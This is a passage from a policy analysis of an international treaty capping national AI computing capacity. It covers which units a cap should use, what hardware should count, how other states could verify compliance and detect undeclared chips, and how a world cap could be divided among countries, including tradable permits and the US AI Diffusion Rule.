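Negotiators would probably disagree about the balance between the two limits, because each government could pick a technically sound unit that favored its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output for 2026 is almost 200 times that of Huawei chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory when measured in arithmetic, and 71 times when measured in bandwidth.

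### Electrical power and tokens

Electricity companies already meter large data centres, and a power limit would apply to every type of chip without a conversion formula. But the number of chips it allowed would depend on what was metered. SemiAnalysis rates a B300 at 1,200 watts by itself and about 1,900 watts with its share of processors, networking and cooling. A limit of 100 megawatts would allow about 83,000 B300s if it covered only the chips, and about 53,000 if it also covered this supporting equipment. A meter for the whole site would also count the power used for any ordinary computing there.

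Power is also a poor measure of how much work the chips do. In Blablová and Rahman's table of specifications, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 performs 5.4 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as its V100 of 2017. Nvidia says 100 megawatts can supply 40,000 Rubin chips, which would have the 8-bit arithmetic rate of about 350,000 H100s. A country under a power cap could keep expanding its capacity by buying more efficient chips.

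A power cap might treat the newest Nvidia and Huawei chips about equally. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Huawei's 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300, while Huawei's older 910C uses about three times as much as the 950DT. But like a cap on annual FLOP, a power cap would let a country keep idle chips in reserve.

Power readings are still useful as evidence about declared hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using power meters to check whether the work an operator declares accounts for all the work the chips could have done.

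A cap on tokens would limit AI output directly, but only the operator can count every token, and a state could falsify the count. Tokens from different models also aren't equivalent. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 Huawei chips could in theory process 24 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's smaller model, V4 Flash, or 6.9 trillion with its larger one, V4 Pro. Those totals include both input and output tokens, and a treaty would have to specify whether to count both.

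A token limit could also undermine safety by giving governments a reason to run their most capable models. If every token counted equally against the cap, a government would save none of its allowance by using a small model for simple work.

### How much output a fixed cap would allow

A simple formula relates a cap on arithmetic to the amount of text a country can produce:

Q = K × e × u

Q is tokens per second, K is the capped arithmetic rate in FLOP/s, e is tokens produced per operation, and u is utilisation, the share of the theoretical rate that the chips deliver.

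In the earlier example, both Huawei chips have a K of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and run the same model at 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so e is 5 × 10⁻¹². With 50 users, the 950DT calculates for 10 of every 25 milliseconds, so u is 40 per cent and Q is 2,000 tokens per second. The 950PR calculates for 10 of every 62.5 milliseconds, so u is 16 per cent and Q is 800.

Suppose a whole country's K is 10²¹ FLOP/s, the 8-bit rate of about 505,000 H100s. With the same model and a utilisation of 20 per cent, the country could produce one billion tokens per second. If e then triples every year while K and u stay fixed, output rises to 3 billion tokens per second after one year, 9 billion after two and 27 billion after three. To hold output at one billion, the treaty would have to reduce the cap to the equivalent of about 19,000 H100s after three years.

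The tripling is an assumption to show how the formula works, not a forecast. Output would rise eightfold in three years if e doubled each year, and 3.4-fold if e grew by half each year. Raising utilisation from 20 per cent to the maximum of 100 per cent would multiply output by a further five.

A developer can raise e by designing a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, the Chinese company Meituan's LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion weights but uses an average of 48 billion per token. It needs about 33 times less arithmetic per token than if it used them all. The operator still has to keep all the weights in memory, so the design reduces the arithmetic much more than the memory needed.

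Better training can also let a small model do the work of a larger one. In the summer of 2026, DeepSeek released an updated V4 Flash with the same design and size as the April preview. The company says it substantially outperforms the April preview of the larger V4 Pro on several tests of programming and agentic tasks. If the result holds for other tasks, users could switch from V4 Pro to Flash, which processes about 3.5 times as many tokens on the same chips, by Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimates. The gain would be smaller if the updated model needed more tokens per task.

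Software also has a large effect on how many tokens a chip produces. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements of one rack of GB300s, with each user receiving about 35 tokens per second. The rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one software package and 9,228 with another, a 4.8-fold difference. Since K was the same in both cases, a cap on arithmetic would not capture any of this difference.

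Nvidia claims that a Rubin system can produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the earlier GB200 system, a best case based on one model and one length of prompt and answer. Part of the gain comes from faster arithmetic. An arithmetic cap would count that part, because each Rubin chip uses more of the allowance than the chip it replaces, but a power cap would not count any of the gain.

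These are single comparisons, so they do not establish a yearly rate. They show that a gain of three to five times is possible on the same hardware, at least for an operator that starts with poor software or an inefficient model. An operator that has already made these improvements has less to gain.

Figures for training or cost cannot be used in place of e, because a model can come to need less compute to train without needing less to run, and prices also depend on electricity, competition and profit margins. Nvidia says that Rubin needs a quarter as many chips as the GB200 system to train a certain kind of model, and that it cuts the cost of a token to a tenth. Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold fall in the training compute needed for a modest score.

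A treaty could respond to rising efficiency by lowering K regularly, much as Aguirre's plan would let an agency lower its limits.

### What should count towards the total

Even if governments agreed on a unit, they could reach very different totals for the same country. The rules below follow from the purpose of a national cap, which is to limit what a state could do with the chips available to it.

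The total should include every installed chip, even idle ones, because an operator can quickly switch them on. It should also include working chips in storage. A chip would leave the total only after inspectors had confirmed that it had been destroyed or moved to another country's total. A chip slowed by software should still count at full speed unless its owner cannot reverse the change.

Computing rented abroad is harder to assign to a country. Suppose a country has a cap of one million H100-equivalents, operates 900,000 at home and rents another 300,000 in a neighbouring state. If chips count only where they are located, the country is 100,000 below its cap. If rented chips count towards the user's total, it is 200,000 above. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that AI developers can rent data centres in other jurisdictions to escape checks based on the location of hardware.

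A workable rule would count each chip towards the total of the country where it stands, since that country can inspect the building or cut off its power. Large foreign leases would be an exception and count towards the renter's total instead. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips for several months, and a treaty could set its threshold for leases at a similar level. Every chip would then count once. If the host had not joined the treaty, all the capacity a member rented there would have to count towards the member's total, because no other cap would cover it. Renters could still hide behind intermediaries or split a large lease into small ones, so members would have to require cloud companies to identify their customers.

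The same rule can apply to foreign-owned data centres. If an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia for Malaysian customers, the chips should count towards Malaysia's total. If it uses them mainly to serve customers in the United States, they should count towards the American total, because the company is in effect renting them from itself. Ownership still matters because the company could redirect the chips to American users much faster than it could build a new data centre. The register should therefore record each large site's owner, host country and main users.

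Phones, home computers and game consoles can also run AI models. Twenty million home computers that each reached 50 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers could together do arithmetic about as fast as one million H100s. They would be a poor substitute for a data centre, since most have too little memory for a frontier model, depend on slow connections and belong to people who use them for other things. Registering them all would be very intrusive and bring little benefit. A treaty could leave them out, along with any other hardware below Scher and colleagues' threshold for clusters.

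That exemption should depend on what the hardware can do, not on how the manufacturer markets it. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a card sold for workstations as well as servers, has about the same 4-bit arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth as the Ascend 950PR. It considers it plausible that American AI companies are using such cards to read prompts. A room full of these cards should count the same as a room full of 950PRs.

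Chips that alternate between training and inference should count in full at all times. If a treaty counted only the hours a chip spent on inference, a country could declare half its chips to be training hardware and switch them to inference in a crisis. Product labels would not reliably distinguish the two, since Huawei sells the 950DT for both purposes. Counting these chips in full means the cap would cover all of a country's large-scale AI computing, and any permitted training would count against it. A government that wanted a separate allowance for training would have to show that those chips could not be used for inference.

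## Could other states check that a country is under its cap?

On current rough estimates, other states could check a cap of ten million H100-equivalents to within about 10 per cent, but could not yet verify a cap of one million with any confidence. The main obstacle is undeclared hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that even a thorough effort to trace the world's frontier AI chips to their owners would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which is a tenth of the larger cap and equal to the entire smaller one.

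To check a cap, inspectors may need to count the hardware a country has declared, confirm what it is used for, and search for hardware the country has not declared. If the cap covers all AI computing, they don't need to confirm how the hardware is used, because a chip counts the same toward the cap whatever it is doing. Baker and colleagues reach the same conclusion about what they call a "compute ownership cap".

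A cap on inference alone requires all three tasks. Suppose a country may own two million H100-equivalents but run models on only one million of them. Other states then have to know every day what the remaining million are being used for.

Inspectors would also learn fewer secrets under a cap on all AI computing. Records of use can include model weights, training data and customers' prompts, whereas a register of ownership lists only buildings and chips. A rival could use that list to pick military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk.

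### Counting declared hardware

Counting starts with a country's register of AI chips. Baker and colleagues note that a country could declare whole clusters, but listing individual chips makes its claims easier to verify. Inspectors can then pick entries at random, visit the sites and check that the chips are there.

Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of the registered chips. If 1 per cent of them were missing from their declared sites, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The required sample would be about the same size whether the register listed one million chips or ten million. Detecting a shortfall of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 checks, which is still a small number for an international inspectorate.

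Sampling reveals chips that have left their declared sites, but not chips that were never registered, some of which could be inside declared buildings. The International Atomic Energy Agency deals with a similar problem at nuclear plants by checking their designs, partly through visits during construction, to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. They would also install tamper-evident cameras so that inspectors could tell whether chips had been moved between visits.

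Inspectors can start tracking new chips at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that follows each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. This is practical because few companies make the essential parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits.

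With reliable production figures, states could calculate how many chips were missing:

unaccounted-for chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips on national registers

Baker and colleagues would test the figures by following a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction, using inspections and identity marks that are hard to fake. They consider this less technically demanding than most other methods they examine.

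The sum is only as accurate as the production figures from every country that makes chips, including China. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. They think factories for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build secretly today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. But they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is probably the hardest part of tracking for a treaty between the two.

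If tracking works, states would need to search for hidden hardware only among chips made before the treaty began. Those chips would matter less over time, because AI chips typically last only a few years.

### Confirming what the chips are doing

Under a cap on inference alone, inspectors would have to tell inference from training at the declared sites. One way is to limit or measure the data that passes between groups of chips. In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of a model process different data. At each step they exchange gradients, which are adjustments to the weights, so that the copies stay identical. Copies doing only inference exchange little data, so a slow connection between servers slows training much more than inference.

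Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much more network traffic a server needs for training than for answering users. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Each training step produces about 1.3 terabytes of gradients. If a step takes ten seconds and a server both sends and receives the gradients, the traffic averages about 260 gigabytes a second. A server with 72 chips that only answers users might generate 10,000 tokens a second on each chip. At two bytes a token, that is about 1.4 megabytes a second, less than a hundred-thousandth of the training traffic.

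They then tested the idea on real hardware, in a project that Aaron Scher of MIRI supervised. They used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips (the generation before the H100), joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Software on each server reported its traffic every 15 seconds. The researchers trained two language models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and ran other models that produced text, images and video.

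Training moved an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text generation moved about 10 kilobytes. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes. Video needed less because each clip took so much calculation that the servers sent results only occasionally. Loading a model onto the servers broke the limit, but only briefly and in one direction, so a treaty could make an exception for it.

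The researchers also tried DiLoCo, a published training method that lets each server work alone for long periods. The servers exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still produced bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which the monitoring software easily distinguished from inference.

A fixed limit would hinder this kind of training less than the bursts suggest. At 1 megabyte a second, transferring 10 terabytes would take almost four months, but 100 gigabytes would take only a little over a day. Measuring the total amount of data as well as the speed would help. The researchers set an alert for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, and a connection running constantly at the limit would transfer 3.6.

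The experiment shows that the method can work when the operator cooperates and the system is small. It used four older chips, which are a poor model of a production cluster, and the researchers estimate that a 72-chip server would need more than the 1 megabyte a second they allowed. Their software also ran on the operator's machines, so they describe it as "trivially spoofable" in its present form. They did not test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or methods that train only a small fraction of a model's weights. The amount of traffic also cannot show which model is running.

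The method also has a more basic limitation for a cap on inference. A slow connection between groups of chips can show that they are not training a large model together, but inspectors would be looking for inference on chips that a country has declared as training hardware. Those chips need fast connections for training, and fast connections do not prevent inference. Inspectors could investigate a training site with unusually little traffic, but reinforcement learning would produce long periods of low traffic even at a site that was following the rules.

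They would therefore need to know more about the calculations themselves. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips. Computers that both sides trust could repeat parts of the declared work and check whether the results match. Alternatively, the AI chips could sign their own records of the programs they had run. This relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions are secure enough, because individual researchers with small budgets have defeated similar features in products from leading companies.

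Each of these methods has to protect the operator's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes doing this in a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, that both sides inspect and guard. The operator's equipment would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix the content of some data without revealing it. The operator could later send the data to the neutral centre, where computers would check it against the commitment and run the agreed tests. Only the results would leave the centre.

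A cap on all AI computing would not require controlling what happens inside monitored facilities, the problem on which existing research has concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and found more attention to this problem than to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

### Finding undeclared hardware

Satellites can photograph another country's data centres without its permission. Data centres are recognisable mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, all of which becomes heat, and usually has rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a building this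 small with so much cooling equipment looks unusual.

A site a tenth of that size can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and uses ordinary air-conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts and much weaker below. Their main evidence comes from a program by Joshua Clymer for finding data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

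The 10-megawatt limit will cover more computing as chips become more efficient. Based on Nvidia's power figures, a 10-megawatt site filled with Rubin chips could do 8-bit arithmetic as fast as about 35,000 H100s, three and a half times what Koopmanschap and Barten assume.

Electricity records provide separate evidence if the country or its power companies share them, but this method is much less useful if the country refuses. Data centres, unlike most commercial buildings, use power at a steady rate day and night, but so do smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines (the US government has identified 137 such mines). Including smaller data centres would also mean checking many more sites. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

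Sales records, company documents and building permits can show who bought the chips. Epoch AI, whose count Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China, without naming the companies, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

The chips' owners are known, but Epoch AI has traced only about 15 per cent of the chips, or roughly 3 million, to specific buildings. It looked only for large sites, however. Treaty members would have to locate the rest, mainly by requiring the owners to declare them.

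Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about a million unaccounted-for chips is a judgement rather than a count, based on their expectation that further work will trace many of the 4.5 million. They also conclude that other states could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one of the larger size would be difficult.

The study includes several cautions about these results. The 10,000 figure rests on Clymer's analysis alone, and more effort might reveal smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect. It is very uncertain how much deliberate concealment could achieve. The study covers only specialised AI chips and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which could stop inspectors before any technical limit did.

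A hidden data centre needs builders, maintenance staff, suppliers and officials, any of whom may reveal it even if satellites miss it. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers, regular interviews with staff, and the use of national intelligence. These methods could also help to find hardware spread over many small sites, because they do not depend on there being one large building. Their reliability is hard to predict because it depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are. Automation could also reduce the number of people involved.

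### How large the error could be

The table compares possible amounts of undeclared hardware with caps of one million and ten million H100-equivalents. It treats each chip as one H100-equivalent.

| Undeclared hardware | Where the figure comes from | Share of a 1 million cap | Share of a 10 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Smaller hidden site that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out | 1% | 0.1% |
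| 100,000 | Larger hidden site that they cannot rule out | 10% | 1% |
| 1 million | Their estimate of chips still unaccounted for after further tracing | 100% | 10% |
| 4.5 million | Chips that Epoch AI has not traced to a named company | 450% | 45% |

A country could have several hidden sites, so the error in a national total depends on how many chips they could hold altogether. The estimate of a million chips is therefore a better guide than the figures for single sites, although those are the most encouraging. It gives an error of up to 100 per cent for the smaller cap and 10 per cent for the larger one.

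Both percentages assume that one country has all the missing chips, but some probably belong to small companies, some are in storage and others no longer work. If two rivals each had a cap of ten million chips and one used missing chips to exceed its cap by 10 per cent, almost none of the missing million would be left for the other to hide.

But a missing chip may be faster than an H100. If all the missing chips were Nvidia B300s, a million of them would equal about 2.3 million H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, and the error for the larger cap would rise to 23 per cent. States would need to know which chip models were missing as well as how many chips.

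Negotiators could allow for the error by setting the declared limit below the amount they would tolerate. To be fairly sure that no country had more than ten million H100-equivalents, they could let each declare up to nine million, which leaves room for a million that might be missing from the count. This would not work for a cap of one million, because subtracting the possible million would leave nothing to declare. States would first have to trace most of the missing chips.

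Inspectors would sometimes find inconclusive signs of a violation, such as a building with unexplained cooling equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, and then demand more intrusive access than the treaty normally allows. In an extreme case, inspectors could ask the country to switch off some of its declared clusters during the investigation. That would limit the country's use of its known chips but would not stop a hidden site.

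### Is a large total easier to check than a training limit?

A large national cap is much easier to check than a low training limit, because a small hidden site matters less. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would put a country that was otherwise exactly at its cap 1 per cent over if the cap were one million H100s, or 0.1 per cent over if it were ten million. But at half their theoretical 8-bit rate, the same chips would reach Scher and colleagues' training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours.

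The site in this example is 625 times the size of Scher and colleagues' monitoring threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Monitoring at that scale is very intrusive, Baker and colleagues explain, because a hundred high-end gaming cards have about the same computing power as 33 H100s. Checking how tens of AI chips are used therefore means checking that nobody has secretly assembled a hundred gaming cards. They add that a threshold's size relative to the world's total computing power also matters, because a small fraction of that total can be lost in measurement error.

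The advantage is much smaller when the training limit is high. The hidden 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, and 100,000 H100s would need about four months. Inspectors who could find most sites with 100,000 H100s would have a reasonable chance of enforcing his limit against hidden sites. They could ignore a few thousand scattered chips that were too poorly connected to train a large model together. Those chips would count under a national cap, because they could all run copies of existing models.

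Under a training limit, inspectors must also check what the declared chips are doing, which is unnecessary under a cap on all AI computing. Whether states would accept a 10 per cent error in exchange for simpler inspections depends on what a rival could do with a hidden tenth of its computing capacity, particularly if it used that entire tenth for forbidden work while its declared chips served ordinary customers.

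### What states could do now

Harack and colleagues rated six examples of AI agreements by how well states could verify them. They judged that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that governments would want to keep some of the work secret.

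Their negative conclusion about verification today applies to a cap on inference alone, because that is a rule about what chips compute. It applies less clearly to a cap on all AI computing, and none of their six examples limits the amount of hardware. They say regulation is so hard to verify mainly because countries must demonstrate compliance with rules on computation. A cap on hardware would remove most of that difficulty, but other states would still have to search for undeclared chips.

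How soon states could check each other's AI chip use depends on whether the monitoring equipment goes outside or inside the chips. Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips after as little as several months of concentrated work. New features inside the chips would take several years, because factories would have to produce enough new chips to make up a meaningful share of the total. Replacing existing chips would be faster, but Baker and colleagues calculate that it would cost $120 billion to replace four million H100s at $30,000 each.

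Baker and colleagues are also cautious about the external devices. Precise checks might require one for every AI chip, or millions in total. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both these devices and the features inside chips until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start with relatively little preparation, but states do not know how much to trust them.

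Counting chips requires less invention because registers, site visits and factory records are familiar methods, although no international body yet has the authority to apply them to AI chips. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments begin by tracking AI chips and the machines that make them. They also advise keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could later visit without seeing other secrets.

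Waiting would make the search harder. The million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten describe as missing are about 5 per cent of the 20.2 million in the count they use. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If 5 per cent of those also became untraceable, they would add more than a million to the total that a treaty could not account for.

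## How could a cap be divided among countries?

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, and a rule for dividing a world total would either preserve that ratio or shrink it. Dividing by existing hardware would favour the United States, equal shares for the two powers would favour China, and dividing by population would favour most other countries. No governments have agreed on any of these rules. The closest precedent is the country quotas that the United States wrote for its own chip exports in January 2025 and never enforced.

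### Who has the chips now

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that, since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The US share seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter relaying the same data, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent of each year's new capacity from 2022 to 2024, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. As of May 2025, Epoch AI's database of large clusters put the US share at three-quarters and China's at 15 per cent.

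Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates shares by owner rather than by location, as of the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's capacity, and Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent.

China's share by owner is half its share by location, probably in large part because the ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to the 1.12 million in the ownership count gives about 1.8 million, or 9 per cent of the world total.

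Neither count includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, included them in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026). It estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world's total. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the rented part at roughly a fifth of China's supply. China's starting figure in a negotiation could therefore be 1.1 million, 2 million or 2.8 million, depending on whether the treaty counted chips by owner, location or user.

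Liu and Turobov (2026) argue in *AI supply chain country report* that, across the AI industry, what a government can do depends partly on whether a company has its headquarters in the country or only operates there, and that neither connection by itself gives the government control. Most of the foreign capacity that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants is at three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor. Malaysia can cut off the sites' power, the owners can end the leases, and the tenants decide what to run. If large foreign leases count towards the renter's total, as the earlier section on units suggests, these chips would come out of China's allowance rather than Malaysia's.

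The choice of unit also affects China's starting figure. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which are slow at arithmetic but have fast memory. Measured by arithmetic rate, these chips amount to 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk says an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for inference. Counting each H20 as one H100 would add almost 1.3 million to China's total.

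### Four ways to divide 20 million H100-equivalents

The table divides a world cap of 20 million H100-equivalents, measured by 8-bit arithmetic rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about that figure for world capacity in May 2026, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million. The total is probably well above 20 million now, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A larger cap would raise every number in the table proportionally.

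For existing stock, the table uses Epoch AI's shares by location and treats capacity delivered since 2022 as the capacity in use. The shares of population and economic output are rounded approximations for 2025, with output converted at market exchange rates. Parity here means that other countries keep what they have and the United States and China split the rest equally.

| Rule | United States (millions) | China (millions) | All other countries (millions) |
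|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stock (72%, 10%, 18%) | 14.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Population (4%, 17%, 79%) | 0.8 | 3.4 | 15.8 |
| Economic output (26%, 17%, 57%) | 5.2 | 3.4 | 11.4 |
| US–China parity (41%, 41%, 18%) | 8.2 | 8.2 | 3.6 |

The United States does best if the cap is divided according to existing stock. It would have to give up 43 per cent of its capacity under parity, 64 per cent if shares followed economic output and 94 per cent if they followed population. China gains under all three alternatives. Parity would quadruple its allowance, and either population or output would raise it by 70 per cent.

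The remaining countries, combined in the last column, differ widely. India has about 18 per cent of the world's people but less than 4 per cent of its output, so it would receive 3.6 million H100-equivalents under the population rule and about 0.7 million under the output rule. The European Union would receive about 1.1 million by population and 3.6 million by output. The EU now has less than 5 per cent of the world's capacity, or under 1 million H100-equivalents, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve.

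Even a rule that sounds precise leaves room for dispute over how to measure output. Using purchasing power, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, would raise China's share to about a fifth and lower the US share to about 15 per cent. China would then receive around 4 million and the United States 3 million.

An existing-stock rule also needs a date. A future date would reward countries for buying as many chips as possible before then, so negotiators would do better to choose a past date. The United States would want the most recent one possible, because its share of new chips has been rising.

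The choice of rule also affects whether countries have reason to declare their chips honestly. Under the existing-stock rule, declaring a chip increases a country's allowance, so China would have a reason to reveal smuggled chips and the United States would have a reason to object to counting them. Under the other three rules, a declared chip only uses up the allowance, so a country over its limit gains by hiding hardware. Inspectors would need to look for inflated declarations under the existing-stock rule and for undeclared chips under the others.

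### Tradable permits and the European experience

Countries could also trade their allowances. Suppose one permit lets a state operate one H100-equivalent for one year. The treaty body issues 20 million permits, and at the end of each year every state must hold enough to cover its registered chips. A state with more chips than its permits cover must buy spare permits from other states or switch chips off.

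If countries can trade permits, the initial division affects who pays but need not determine where the computing happens. Under parity, China and the United States would each get 8.2 million permits, but China has 2 million chips and the United States has 14.4 million. China would have 6.2 million spare permits, and the United States would be short by the same number. If China sold all its spare permits to the United States, every chip could stay where it was. At a hypothetical price of $1,000 per permit, the United States would pay China $6.2 billion a year.

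The treaty body could instead auction all the permits. It would not need a formula for dividing them, but the richest and most determined buyers would get the most. Countries would then argue over how to share the revenue, which would be $20 billion a year at the same invented price. Dividing it by population would give India about $3.6 billion.

The EU Emissions Trading System has worked similarly since 2005. The EU limits total emissions from power stations, factories and airlines, and each company must hand in one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply does so and sells its spare permits to one that can't.

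The EU's carbon market went badly in its early years, mainly because of how governments gave out the permits. From 2005 to 2007, they gave companies almost all of them free, largely in proportion to past emissions. Each national government drew up its own allocations, with poor data and an interest in protecting its own industries. Together they issued more permits than companies needed. When the first audited emissions figures came out in 2006, the price fell by about half within days, and by the end of 2007 those permits were almost worthless.

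Many power companies also raised their prices to reflect the market value of permits they had received for free, and kept the profit. After 2008, a recession cut emissions and left a surplus that grew to about two billion permits. The EU responded by auctioning most permits for electricity generation from 2013 and creating a reserve in 2019 that takes surplus permits off the market. Criminals also exploited the system through tax fraud and by stealing permits from electronic accounts.

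A treaty on computing could copy the auctions, the audited data and the reserve. Giving out free permits based on existing hardware would probably repeat the windfall, since cloud companies could charge customers more for scarce computing without paying for their permits.

### When a permit has military value

Governments would care who buys AI permits, because a million chips matter much more to a government if they belong to its rival. The EU need not care which company buys a carbon permit, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. China, for example, might refuse to sell its 6.2 million spare AI permits at any commercial price, because leaving them unused would force the United States to switch off 6.2 million H100-equivalents. The United States might pay Brazil or India not to sell to China.

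Prices would then reflect fear as well as demand for computing. In a crisis, both powers might buy every permit on offer, leaving hospitals and firms in smaller countries unable to afford the permits they need. The EU can fine a company that runs short of permits and make it hand in the missing ones later, but a government preparing for war would have little reason to fear a fine.

Treaty members could restrict trade to reduce these dangers. They could make permits expire every year to prevent hoarding, require approval for large sales, or forbid any state to hold more than a set share. Each restriction gives up some of the benefit of trading. Under the population rule, for example, the United States would start with 0.8 million permits. If no state could hold more than 40 per cent of the total, the United States could buy enough to raise its holding to 8 million, but would still have to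 switch off 6.4 million of its current 14.4 million.

A country also needs chips to use its permits. At Huawei's expected output for 2026, China would need about seven years to fill the gap between 2 million and 8.2 million, even if none of its chips wore out. As long as American export controls remained, the United States would largely decide how quickly China could use its allowance. Negotiators would probably have to discuss the controls and the allowances together.

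### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set numerical computing quotas for most countries in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule was an export control that the importing countries had not agreed to, and it set no ceiling on capacity in the United States.

*Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen close partners in Tier 1 could buy advanced chips without quotas. China and other countries under US arms embargoes were in Tier 3 and remained under an effective ban. All other countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, were in Tier 2.

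Each Tier 2 country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A country that aligned its export controls with those of the United States could import up to twice as much. Chips below the control threshold, such as the H20, did not count toward the limit.

A fifth possible rule is to give every country the same quota, but this makes capacity per person very uneven. India and Switzerland, both in Tier 2, had the same quota, which came to one H100 for every 180 people in Switzerland and one for every 29,000 in India.

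Much larger quantities could enter through approved companies. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips belonging to a company with the right authorisation counted against a separate company limit rather than the host country's quota. Goujon and colleagues report that a company based in Tier 1 could place up to 7 per cent of its worldwide capacity in a single Tier 2 country. Based on Epoch AI's later estimate of Google's holdings, 7 per cent of Google's capacity would be 350,000 H100-equivalents, seven times the basic country quota. An approved company based in a Tier 2 country could install up to 320,000 H100-equivalents in any one country by 2027.

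The country quota therefore mainly limited chips owned by companies that the United States had not vetted. American companies with the widest authorisation also had to keep at least half their capacity in the United States, so the rule set a minimum for capacity there, whereas a treaty cap would set a maximum.

Goujon and colleagues criticise the rule as highly interventionist and say that some of its ratios and caps defied market logic. The rule divided the EU's single market by placing member states in different tiers. Tier 2 countries had no path to Tier 1, however closely they cooperated. Goujon and colleagues also question the rule's assumption that the United States could make other countries dependent on its technology before China had enough chips to offer an alternative.

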